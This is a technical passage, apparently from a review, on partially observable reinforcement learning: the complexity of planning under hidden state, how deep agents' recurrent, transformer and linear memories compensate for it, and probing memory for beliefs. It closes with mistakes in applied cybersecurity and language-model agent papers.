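| 2 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 640,000 |
| 4 | 25.6 million |
| 5 | 1.02 billion |

A description such as "the agent brakes when it sees a red light" is incomplete for an agent with memory, because the agent may brake after some histories that end with a red light and not after others. Checking the response to each of the ten observations once would fully describe a deterministic memoryless policy, but for an agent with memory it would cover only ten of the billion possible histories after five actions.

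In some problems, most of these distinctions don't matter because old information goes out of date. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) relies on a condition called filter stability. Under this condition, if two agents with different beliefs because of their different pasts take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by at least a fixed fraction. If that fraction is one half, ten shared steps reduce the distance to at most 0.1% of what it was, and a policy that uses only the last ten steps loses little. The T-shaped maze does not meet the condition, because an agent that started on blue and one that started on red still have completely different beliefs at the junction, however long the corridor is.

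### How hard it is to find the best policy

For a finite MDP, a computer can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. With K states, K actions and K steps, it considers K possible next states for each combination, which takes about K⁴ operations, as *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes. For K = 100, that is 100 million operations, which a laptop can easily do.

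Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the same problem with hidden states is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved it.

Planning remains hard even when the agent's memory is limited. Littman showed that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time method. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) considers policies with a short description and places the search for the best one in a class between NP and PSPACE. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard in this setting.

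If there is no fixed number of steps, the difficulty depends on the objective. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known results. Some of the problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

| Question | Finite MDP | POMDP in general |
|---|---|---|
| How much reward can an agent earn in a fixed number of steps? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
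| How much discounted reward can it earn, to a given precision? | Polynomial time | Computable |
| Can it reach a goal with probability 1? | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
| What is its best chance of ever reaching the goal, to a given precision? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| What is its best chance of avoiding bad states forever, to a given precision? | Polynomial time | Computable |

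Discounting helps because it makes rewards in the distant future negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so the computer can stop there. The computation can still be impractical, because with 10 observations and 4 actions there are about 10¹⁰⁵ histories of that length. Even when an approximate answer is computable, an exact one may not be. No algorithm can decide in general whether any policy earns more than a given discounted total.

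Without discounting, the computer may never reach a point where it can safely stop calculating. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can estimate the highest probability of reaching a goal, even to within one third. An algorithm can decide whether the agent can reach the goal with probability exactly 1. But *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) points out that no algorithm can decide whether the agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1.

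These results cover POMDPs in general, including ones constructed to be difficult. Researchers have since found several kinds of POMDP that are easier:

- In a *revealing* POMDP, each time the environment enters a state, there is some chance that the agent is told which state it is. Asadi and colleagues prove that the best chance of reaching a goal can then be approximated in exponential time.
- In a *posterior-deterministic* POMDP, the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state, so an agent that once knows the state never loses track of it. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the best chance of reaching a goal is computable to any precision for this class.
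- In an *observable* POMDP, different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different predictions about what the agent will observe. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) shows that a near-optimal policy for such a problem has a fairly short description, whereas an optimal policy may need exponential space.
- Some POMDPs give the agent no observations at all. For one class of these, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024), in *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, show that an algorithm can approximate the best long-run average reward, which is impossible for such problems in general.

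The posterior-deterministic class includes the tiger problem if the game ends when the agent opens a door. It also includes the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues when there are finitely many possible environments, because the environment never changes and the agent sees its state. It does not include the four-square corridor, because a robot that knows it is on the first square and tries to go east may move to the second square or stay where it is, and the two squares look the same.

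### Policies with limited memory

Deep reinforcement-learning agents rarely compute an exact belief. They act on a memory state, such as the last four screens or the hidden vector of a recurrent network, and update it at each step from the previous memory state, the last action and the new observation:

zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, oₜ₊₁, aₜ)

A summary of the history can replace the belief if it predicts both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. Sinha and Mahajan apply these two conditions to the memory state zₜ, which they call the "agent state". If zₜ meets both, some optimal policy is again deterministic and fixed over time.

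Mahajan (2025), in a talk also called *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, lists frame stacks and recurrent networks among the memories that do not generally meet these conditions. When a memory doesn't meet them, working backwards from the last step no longer finds the best policy. That method calculates the value of a choice from the value of the next memory state, so the next memory must contain all the relevant information in the current one. A frame stack can lose some of that information because it drops its oldest screen at every step. Mahajan compares the agent to a team in which a different member decides at each step and each member knows some things the others don't.

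When the state is hidden, an agent can do much better by changing its rule over time. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of numbered cells. In each cell, one action earns +1 and moves the agent forward, while the other earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The right action varies irregularly from cell to cell, and the agent sees only whether its cell's number is odd or even. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed deterministic rule based on odd and even earns about 4.0. An agent that follows a prepared list of actions, one for each step, can always choose the right action and earns 10. Their simulations suggest that randomising barely improves on the fixed rule.

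An agent with perfect memory can always do as well with a deterministic policy as with a randomised one. Sinha and Mahajan prove that the same is true of an agent with limited memory if its policy may change over time. The fair coin therefore helps in the two-state example only because a memoryless policy can track neither the time nor its last action.

If a memory state meets the two conditions only approximately, the loss has a bound. Let ε be the average error in predicted reward and δ the average error in predicting the next memory state, with later errors counting for less. The policy obtained by treating the memory state as a true state then falls short of the best history-based policy by at most

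2/(1 − γ) × (ε + γδρ)

where ρ measures how much the estimated values vary between memory states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the memory predicts itself perfectly but is wrong about the reward by 0.05 at each step. The loss is then at most 20 × 0.05 = 1, and no policy can earn more than 10. With an error of 0.5, the bound would be 10 and would guarantee nothing. The bound also can't be checked directly in most deep-learning applications, because computing the errors requires the predictions that the full history would give.

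Recent theory covers agents more like the ones people train. Earlier results on how fast neural networks learn good policies covered mainly MDPs. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) gives similar guarantees for neural networks that act on a finite memory in POMDPs. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, study teams of agents that each see different things. Finding the best joint policy for such a team is even harder than finding the best policy for a single agent. Their method runs in polynomial time and finds a local optimum, which is a set of policies that the method can't improve further, though a better set may exist. In their tests, agents with more memory states earned more reward.

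### Arguments about optimal agents

Some arguments about how AI systems will behave assume that the agent is optimal. This assumption is fairly clear in an MDP, but in a POMDP one must also specify which policies the agent could have followed, because optimal behavior can differ greatly between classes of policies. In the two-state example, the best policy with one step of memory alternates between A and B, while the best policy without memory chooses almost at random.

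For large problems, an agent that follows an optimal policy may be impossible to run in practice. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, most likely, no efficient program can carry out an optimal policy for every POMDP, even with unlimited time to prepare it in advance. A long training run would not get around this, because the difficulty lies partly in choosing each action while the agent is running.

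Deep reinforcement-learning agents aren't optimal in MDPs either. The polynomial-time methods for MDPs need time that grows with the number of states, and an Atari console with 128 bytes of memory has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. The hardness results also describe the worst case, and a particular POMDP may be easy. So the results don't show that hidden state makes a given agent much less capable, but they make it harder to justify the premise by appealing to what an ideal planner would compute, since that computation may be infeasible even for problems with a short description.

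Even if we assume only that the agent is nearly optimal, its behaviour remains uncertain, because policies with similar rewards can behave quite differently. In the tiger problem, the best policy waits until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than the other, and it opens the tiger's door in about 3% of rounds. Waiting for a lead of three growls earns about 9% less per step but reduces that rate to about 0.5%. A prediction based on near-optimality has to hold for every policy within the allowed margin, including policies that make the dangerous mistake several times more or less often than the optimal one.

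## How do deep agents make up for what they cannot see?

Deep reinforcement-learning agents usually cannot compute an exact belief, so they rely on a memory state, and training for reward shapes how they use it. These agents often do well on partially observed tasks, but a high score does not show whether their memory amounts to a belief.

### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the memory state is a vector of numbers, hₜ, with the update

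hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Further layers turn hₜ into a value or a probability for each action. Papers on recurrent networks usually call hₜ the "hidden state", but it is not the hidden state of a POMDP.

The update u is often a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or its older relative, long short-term memory (LSTM). Leaving out the last action, which designers can append to the observation, the GRU's update is

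h̃ₜ = tanh(W oₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new memory. The entries of zₜ and rₜ, called gates, lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from the observation and the old memory. Where an entry of zₜ is close to 0, the old number stays, and where it is close to 1, the candidate replaces it. In the T-shaped maze, a network could set an entry of zₜ to 1 on the coloured square and to 0 in the corridor to carry the colour to the junction. Even a value of 0.01 in the corridor would leave only 37% of the stored number after 100 steps.

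Hausknecht and Stone applied this method to Atari games in 2015. They took the network that plays from four stacked screens, replaced one of its layers with an LSTM of the same size, and gave it one screen at a time. The two networks scored about the same on most of the nine ordinary games tested. The recurrent network scored much higher on Frostbite (2875 against 519), but much lower on Beam Rider (3269 against 6923). Its Frostbite score jumped late in training, when it learned to finish the first level reliably. These scores are not strong evidence about memory, because four screens already show everything that matters in these games.

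Hausknecht and Stone ran a better test by training both networks on the normal games and then blanking screens at random during evaluation. Both networks scored lower, but the recurrent one kept a larger share of its original score at every rate of blanking.

Over the next few years, many papers used a recurrent agent as a baseline and reported beating it with their own specialised method. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, traced much of this gap to poor implementations of the recurrent agent. Their own version learned faster and reached higher final scores than the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments, all taken from the papers that had introduced those methods. The part of the agent that picks actions and the part that estimates their value needed separate memories, because sharing one hindered learning.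 Adding past rewards to the input raised the score by up to 30% in some problems. The underlying learning algorithm and the length of history used in training also mattered.

*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (Kiram, Youkana and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. When the agents could see everything, the recurrent agent scored 388.8 and the memoryless agent scored 367.7. When the number of healthy cells was hidden and the other readings were noisy, the recurrent agent scored 380.4 and the memoryless agent scored −49.8. The memoryless agent's results also varied greatly between training runs.

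However, the comparison probably overstates how much memory helps. The reward at each step is the healthy-cell count minus the tumour-cell count, each relative to its starting value, minus the dose. The recurrent agent receives past rewards as input, so it can add the tumour reading and the dose back to the reward and recover the hidden healthy-cell count almost directly. A hospital could not supply that reward without counting the healthy cells.

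### Transformers and linear memories

At each step, a transformer reprocesses a fixed-length window of past inputs and computes how much weight to give each one, rather than updating a vector. It can retrieve any input in the window directly, no matter how long ago it came, but it loses everything before the window, as a frame stack does. The amount of computation grows with the square of the window's length.

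Language-model agents often make up for their limited context window by writing notes to an external store and searching it later. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes such stores as approximations of the belief. The agent uses its current observation as the search query, so it may fail to retrieve a relevant note if nothing in that observation resembles the note.

Linear recurrent units go back to a single memory vector but simplify its update to

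hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + B oₜ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers. The size of each number sets how fast an entry fades. With 0.9, almost nothing is left of an input after 100 steps (about 0.003%), whereas 0.999 preserves 90% of it. Without a nonlinear function between steps, a computer can process a whole recorded sequence in parallel, which makes training much faster. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, use a related update in which the matrix preserves the length of the memory vector, so that old information does not fade through repeated multiplication. Their agents earned up to two or three times as much reward as the baselines on some memory tasks.

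It is a little surprising that linear memories work so well, because Bayes' rule is not linear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain it by taking logarithms. Let wₜ hold the logarithm of each state's probability, leaving out the final rescaling. The belief update then becomes

wₜ = log(T exp(wₜ₋₁)) + log Pr(oₜ | s)

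where T is the matrix of transition probabilities for the last action. The observation simply adds a term. The trouble is in the first part, which adds up probabilities from different previous states before taking the logarithm. If each state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one, there is nothing to add up. T only reorders the entries, and the whole update is linear.

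The tiger problem is a case of this, since listening leaves the tiger where it is. The logarithm of the odds that the tiger is on the left starts at 0. Each growl on the left adds log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73, and each growl on the right subtracts the same amount. Two growls on the left give 3.47, or a probability of 0.97. The agent can therefore track the belief exactly with one number and one addition per step until it opens a door. In the four-square corridor, however, a move may succeed or fail, so the agent can reach the same square from two others, and a linear memory cannot reproduce the update exactly.

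Zhao and colleagues also study almost deterministic transitions, where irregular moves have probability proportional to a small number ε. They construct a linear memory that identifies the true state with a long-run error rate of order ε log(1/ε), the same order as exact Bayesian updating. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces ε log(1/ε) by a factor of nearly seven. The guarantee covers which state is most likely but not how likely it is, and an agent in the tiger problem needs both to decide whether to open a door.

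They tested the idea on a ring of twelve positions with four noisy beacons, where each move may overshoot or slip with probability 0.05. The agent that received the exact belief earned the most reward. The agent with the hand-built linear memory came close, and agents that learned a linear memory from scratch did worse than both. When transitions are highly random, the theory is less useful, but so is memory. In a two-state example where the next state is a coin flip, past observations give no information about the present state.

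### Explicit beliefs

Engineers in robotics and aerospace routinely compute an approximate belief and pass it to the controller. A common method is the particle filter, which represents the belief as a few hundred or thousand weighted guesses about the state, called particles. At every step, the filter moves each particle according to the transition model and adjusts its weight according to how well it fits the new observation. Occasionally, it also replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones. The method follows the prediction and weighting steps of Bayes' rule, but it requires a model of the environment.

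A neural network also needs an input of fixed size, which an unordered cloud of particles does not provide. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of summarising the particles, plus frame stacking, on eight tasks, keeping the source of particles and the learning algorithm the same. The simplest summary is the mean and the covariance (the spread in each direction). One task was designed to make this summary fail. A target hides in one of two dens, a likely one near the centre of an arena and an unlikely one farther out on the other side. In half of the episodes, the arrangement is rotated by 180 degrees about the centre. Both arrangements have the same mean and covariance, so the agent cannot use the summary to tell them apart, and entering a den from the wrong arrangement ends the episode.

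Richer summaries did better in most tasks, though the results depended heavily on how the researchers trained them. In one task, the agent has to name a hidden whole number from 1 to 50 after receiving noisy hints. The hints are all odd if the number is odd and all even if it is even. No summary produced more than 57% success when trained on reward alone. One network succeeded 22% of the time with that training, 62% when Gupta and colleagues first trained it to reconstruct the particles, and 87% when they first trained it to predict the probability of each number.

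In two search-and-rescue tasks, where the agent must find the faintest or the most scattered of five radio signals, learning to reconstruct the particles hardly helped. A summary that contains nearly the whole belief can therefore still be a poor basis for action, because the policy has to extract the relevant information from it.

Another option is to have the recurrent network represent uncertainty explicitly. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the usual memory vector with two parts, one for an estimate and one for how uncertain that estimate is. This makes the memory easier to interpret only if training causes the uncertainty part to track the agent's actual errors.

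### How much of the score comes from memory?

A recurrent agent that beats a memoryless one on a partially observed task may have worked out what was hidden, or it may have benefited from a larger network or an easier learning problem. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, found an example in a popular set of tests where a simulated robot has to walk or run while either its positions or its velocities are hidden. Over 30 training runs per setting, recurrent agents with half of the variables hidden more often than not beat a memoryless agent with the full state, which one would expect to do best.

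Tao and colleagues call a task *memory improvable* if an agent with more information about the state scores higher than an otherwise similar agent with less. Without such a gap, a gain from adding memory is little evidence that the agent is coping with hidden state. Their benchmark, POBAX, contains only tasks that pass this test. In its version of Battleship, for example, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit, and has to remember where it has already fired. Tao and colleagues tested a recurrent network, a recurrent network trained to reduce the λ-discrepancy, and a transformer. All three did better than agents that used only the current observation, but fell short of the agents or calculated strategies used as the upper reference. Whether a task is memory improvable depends on the network size and other training settings as well as the environment.

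Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separate the influences more cleanly. They built ten games in two versions each, one fully observed and one partially observed, with the same rules, actions and screen format. Training an agent on both versions gives two measurements:

- The *Observability Gap* is the score with memory on the fully observed version minus the score with memory on the partially observed one.
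- The *Memory Bias* is the score with memory on the fully observed version minus the score without memory on the same version.

It follows that

score with memory, partially observed = score without memory, fully observed + Memory Bias − Observability Gap

Two of the seven memory designs tested, GDN and MinGRU, had almost the same average score on the partially observed games, 0.469 and 0.471. But GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller than MinGRU's, and its bias was 0.091 worse. GDN was better at recovering the hidden information but lost that advantage by making learning harder, which the average scores alone don't show.

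The Memory Bias was negative for all seven designs. In the robot tests of Tao and colleagues, it must have been positive and larger than the gap, because the recurrent agents performed better. So the side effects of adding memory can be positive or negative, depending on the tasks and the training method.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether earlier screens affected their trained agents' estimates of an action's value. In a fully observed game they should not, because the current screen contains everything relevant. The researchers calculated how much a small change in each earlier screen would alter the estimates at the end of the episode. Screens from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial effect in every game and with every memory design, even though the networks had a connection that let them bypass the memory. Wang and colleagues call this *value smearing*.

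Memory can make agents fragile. When researchers added noise to one past screen, or shuffled the first few observations, the agent's preferred action could change many steps later. In a recurrent network, a single odd observation can stay in memory and distort much later decisions. The researchers did not test whether language models trained with reinforcement learning have the same problem.

### Memory without training

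In October 2026, Wang, He and Jin reported in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* that an agent often does not need to learn what to remember. They gave the recurrent units fixed random weights and trained only the layers around them.

| Test | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall of one bit (steps) | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
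| Average score, 18 small memory tasks | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Average score, 7 robot-control settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Average score, 4 games played from pixels | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The frozen GRU lost about 11% on the small memory tasks and less elsewhere, while the frozen linear recurrent unit (LRU) sometimes beat the trained LRU.

A small example shows how random memory can be useful. Suppose two entries of a linear memory fade at different rates, 0.9 and 0.5 per step, and the agent receives the numbers x₁ and then x₂. The entries are now 0.9x₁ + x₂ and 0.5x₁ + x₂. Their difference is 0.4x₁, so a later layer can recover x₁ by subtracting one entry from the other and dividing by 0.4. With hundreds of entries that fade at different rates, later layers can recover much of the earlier input, and training only has to find the right combinations.

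The layers that mix the memory's entries after each recurrent unit affect performance. When Wang, He and Jin froze these layers too, the score on the 18 small tasks fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU. They also cite earlier work in which agents with frozen memories failed at tasks that require counting or accumulating evidence, and a randomly chosen update is less likely to do either well.

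### Is the memory state a belief?

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that the belief and a recurrent memory have updates of the same form:

bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Since the belief is sufficient for acting optimally, a network trained for reward might learn to make u behave like f. Saying that it has learned this could mean that an outsider can decode information about the hidden state from the memory, that the policy uses this information, or that the memory changes with each observation as Bayes' rule requires. The evidence is strong for the first claim and much weaker for the other two, at least for agents trained on reward.

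Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent Q-networks on problems with known models, so they could calculate or closely approximate the correct belief. They then estimated the mutual information between this belief and the network's memory, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The mutual information rose during training, and agents with higher values tended to earn more reward. It fell for variables that didn't affect the best action. The networks seem to have kept the part of the belief that was useful for control and dropped the rest.

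Decoding a belief from an agent's memory doesn't prove that the memory computed it. The history determines the belief, so a memory that merely stored the raw list of observations and actions would have the highest possible mutual information with the belief, and the decoder would do all the inference. Similarly, the memory in a frozen network is untrained, yet later layers can extract a clue from 256 steps ago. A linear probe can do less of the inference itself, because it can only take weighted sums of the memory's entries. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, applied such probes to a transformer trained to predict the joint output of two interacting random processes. The probes explained at least 99.2% of the variation in the correct belief about each process.

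Ehrlich and colleagues regard the probe results as only correlational, so they tested whether the network uses what the probes found. They replaced the part of the network's activity that encodes the belief about one process with the corresponding part from a different sequence. If the network relies on this part, its prediction should change to the one that follows from the new belief. The swap moved the prediction about 98% of the way there. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between. However, the method did not work for every process they tried, and their transformer predicts symbols rather than acting for reward.

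For agents that do, the evidence is more indirect. Lambrechts and colleagues found a link between mutual information and reward, which fits the idea that the policy uses the information, but a generally better-trained network could produce the same pattern. The experiments on POPGym Arcade show that old observations affect an agent's choices, but not that they do so through a belief.

Some networks come very close to Bayes' rule. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers matched the exact probabilities to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, on tasks designed so that the networks could not have memorised the answers. Networks of similar size without attention had errors orders of magnitude larger. But the task in these experiments was to infer probabilities. Training on reward gives a weaker incentive to infer them accurately, because a more accurate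 belief does not increase the agent's reward unless it changes the agent's actions.

Value smearing is evidence against Bayesian updating in the agents that show it. When the current screen reveals the state, earlier screens are irrelevant under Bayes' rule. This is about the easiest Bayesian update, yet the agents' value estimates still depended on old screens. The tests with noisy screens are less conclusive, because Bayes' rule is undefined when the model gives an observation zero probability.

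### Reading an agent's assumptions

Someone inspecting an agent can misjudge what it believes about its situation even when decoding works perfectly, as the tiger problem shows. Suppose an agent opens a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than the other. While it listens, its memory needs only three values: left ahead by one, even, and right ahead by one. A probe would match these to beliefs of 0.85, 0.5 and 0.15 that the tiger is on the left.

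The figure 0.85 comes from the analyst's model of the environment, not from the agent. Waiting for a lead of two also earns the most reward per step when listening is right 90% or 95% of the time. An agent trained at either of those accuracies could have exactly the same memory and policy, but the probe would map "left ahead by one" to 0.90 or 0.95. So the memory does not encode how reliable the growls are. If listening became right only 65% of the time, the agent would still open doors at a lead of two, and the analyst's decoded probabilities would be wrong even though nothing inside the agent had changed.

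A successful probe shows that information is available to the agent, but not what probability the agent acts on. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the agent lacks the information, since the memory may hold it in a form the probe cannot read. Changing the memory and watching how the agent behaves is more informative, especially if the action changes at the point where a different belief would make another action better. The result still applies mainly to histories like the ones tested, because an unusual observation can push a recurrent memory into values it never took in training.

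Gupta and colleagues see this as a reason to compute beliefs explicitly. After an accident, investigators could check whether the belief was wrong or whether the policy selected a bad action given a correct belief. But they would also have to check what information the policy received from the belief. In the task with the two arrangements of dens, the particle filter may clearly show which arrangement is in place, while a policy that receives only the mean and covariance cannot distinguish them.

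## Where does practice depart from the textbook assumptions?

An agent can make up for hidden state only if its designers notice that something is hidden and give it a memory or some other remedy. In applied work, they often don't. The clearest figures come from cybersecurity, where researchers train agents to defend networks, find flaws in websites and disguise malware. Hidden state is common in this field. For example, a defender's observations may not show that an intruder holds a stolen password or has left a way back into a machine.

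### A count from cybersecurity

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Their search found 1,603 different papers. They kept those that had appeared in highly ranked venues or averaged more than ten citations a year, which left 363, and then those whose main contribution was to apply deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem. Two reviewers independently rated each paper for eleven common mistakes. One of these is to treat a partially observed task as fully observed without doing anything about it:

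| Rating | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly present | 20 | 30.3% |
| Partially present | 20 | 30.3% |
| Not present | 26 | 39.4% |

Of the 66 papers, 40 have the problem to some degree, and eight of those acknowledge it but leave it in place. The middle rating covers milder cases, so we can't say that all 40 ignore hidden state. The 26 papers in the last row include some whose tasks had no hidden state, so among the papers that did face hidden state, at least 61% have the problem.

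The reviewers agreed on 81.5% of their ratings before discussing them. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.712. Both figures cover all eleven mistakes together, so agreement about hidden state alone may have been higher or lower. When the evidence was ambiguous, they chose the milder rating. They also found that 39 papers left some part of their MDP unclear, and 22 did not fully specify the state space, so readers cannot tell what is missing from the state.

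How people learn the subject may be part of the explanation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) devotes a chapter to MDPs and about a page to handling partial observability, in a later chapter on learning from demonstrations.

McFadden and colleagues argue that hidden state often becomes a vulnerability after training. A policy can be optimal in the simulator and still have blind spots, because it never learned to infer what it could not see. This matters more in security than in Atari games, where nobody arranges the hidden state to hurt the agent. An attacker can look for situations that the defender cannot tell apart from normal activity, and stay in them. The average result over simulated attacks may then greatly overstate how well the defence works.

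To measure the effect, McFadden and colleagues retrained Link, an agent that searches for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another person's browser. Link builds an attack string step by step. In the published version, one input feature stands for several HTML tags, such as those for images, video and audio, so different strings can look identical to the agent. The designers had introduced this state aliasing by accident. McFadden and colleagues gave the merged features separate values, which increased the number of inputs from 47 to 53, and trained each version 20 times. On average, the agent's detection rate on 32 known flaws rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, or about three more flaws.

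The evidence for this improvement is weak, although they call it significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the two versions run from 59.4% to 90.9% and from 76.7% to 94.0%. If the runs were independent, an approximate interval for the difference would run from −8 to +28 percentage points, which includes no improvement. Even if the gain is real, it might have come from an input that was easier to learn from, the kind of side effect that the POBAX benchmark is designed to rule out.

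The review contains a small error. It lists two ways the Markov assumption can fail: the future may depend on the whole history, or the next state may not depend on the current state and action at all. The second case satisfies the assumption. If an agent classifies a stream of unrelated files, past files do not help predict the next one, which is all the Markov condition requires. The review also makes the sounder objection that such a task has no real sequence of decisions, so a simpler method would suit it better.

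### POMDPs in name only

Some recent papers on language-model agents make the opposite mistake. They describe the problem as a POMDP, but their equations define an MDP whose states are the observations.

In a POMDP, the probability of the next observation depends on the belief, and so in general on the whole history:

Pr(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = Σₛ′ O(s′, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) · Σₛ T(s, aₜ, s′) bₜ(s)

A paper that replaces hₜ on the left with the current observation alone assumes that earlier observations and actions add nothing to the prediction.

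Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, make this replacement. So do Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, avoid it by counting the history as the state. All three papers say that they use a POMDP:

| | Standard POMDP | Wang and colleagues | Szot and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
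|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of sₜ | Hidden state | Current observation | (Not used for a state) | Full history |
| Next step | The hidden state changes and produces a new observation | P(sₜ₊₁ given sₜ, aₜ) | o₂ = T(o₁, a₁) | No equation |
| Input to the policy | The history, if the agent has memory | The history | The goal and the current observation | The history |
| Reward | For each state and action | For the whole attempt | At the end, for success | 0 or 1 for the whole attempt |

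The mistake does not harm the main training method, which is similar in all three papers. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. Because this calculation never estimates the value of an observation from the value of the next one, it avoids the bootstrapping error in the T-shaped maze.

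In ENVRL, however, the mistake does reach the algorithm. Wang and colleagues add a second training objective, in which the model has to predict the next observation:

L = −E[log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

One of their test environments is ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. When the agent opens a fridge, whether it sees an apple may depend on whether it put one there ten steps earlier. If the apple is there in half of the attempts, the best prediction under this objective is 50%, even when the history shows whether the apple is there. The 50% also depends on the agent's current behavior, so the target shifts during training.

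The extra objectives still helped. Together with a third, which trains the model to infer the action from two successive observations, they raised a small model's success rate on ALFWorld to 77.4%, compared with 72.8% without them, and its rate on WebShop to 67.0%, compared with 56.8%. Without the prediction objective, the ALFWorld rate fell to 71.9%. A blurred prediction target can evidently be better than none, and the prediction objective's weight falls to zero by the end of training. Wang and colleagues do not compare it with a version that predicts from the history, so we don't know how much the mistake hurts performance.

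Hidden state could also affect GiGPO, another training method, which compares the actions taken in intermediate states that recur across attempts. Two attempts may show the same description of a kitchen when the agent has chilled the apple in only one of them, and GiGPO would then treat two different situations as the same. Any such errors did not cancel its advantage on ALFWorld, where it scored 86.7% against 72.8% for the simpler method.

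Szot and colleagues leave it unclear whether their agent has any memory. In one of their environments, a robot in a house might have to put all the apples in the fridge. Each observation describes only what the robot is holding and what is in front of it, so a policy that used only the current observation could not keep track of which rooms it had searched. If the model's prompt includes earlier turns, the equations are correct, but oₜ is then a history rather than a single observation. The paper's equations and pseudocode fit either reading. Szot and colleagues say that they leave out some elements of the model for brevity, but readers can fill in a missing element more easily than they can interpret an ambiguous equation.

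Ji and colleagues also omit the hidden state from their definition, but their theory depends on that definition. They define Ψ(s) as the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve from s. This number is well defined when s is a history, but may not be when s is a single observation. At the junction of the T-shaped maze, an agent that remembers the first colour can succeed every time, while one that has forgotten it can do no better than chance.

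### What a correct POMDP still assumes

A correctly written POMDP drops the assumption that the agent sees the state, but keeps several others from the MDP.

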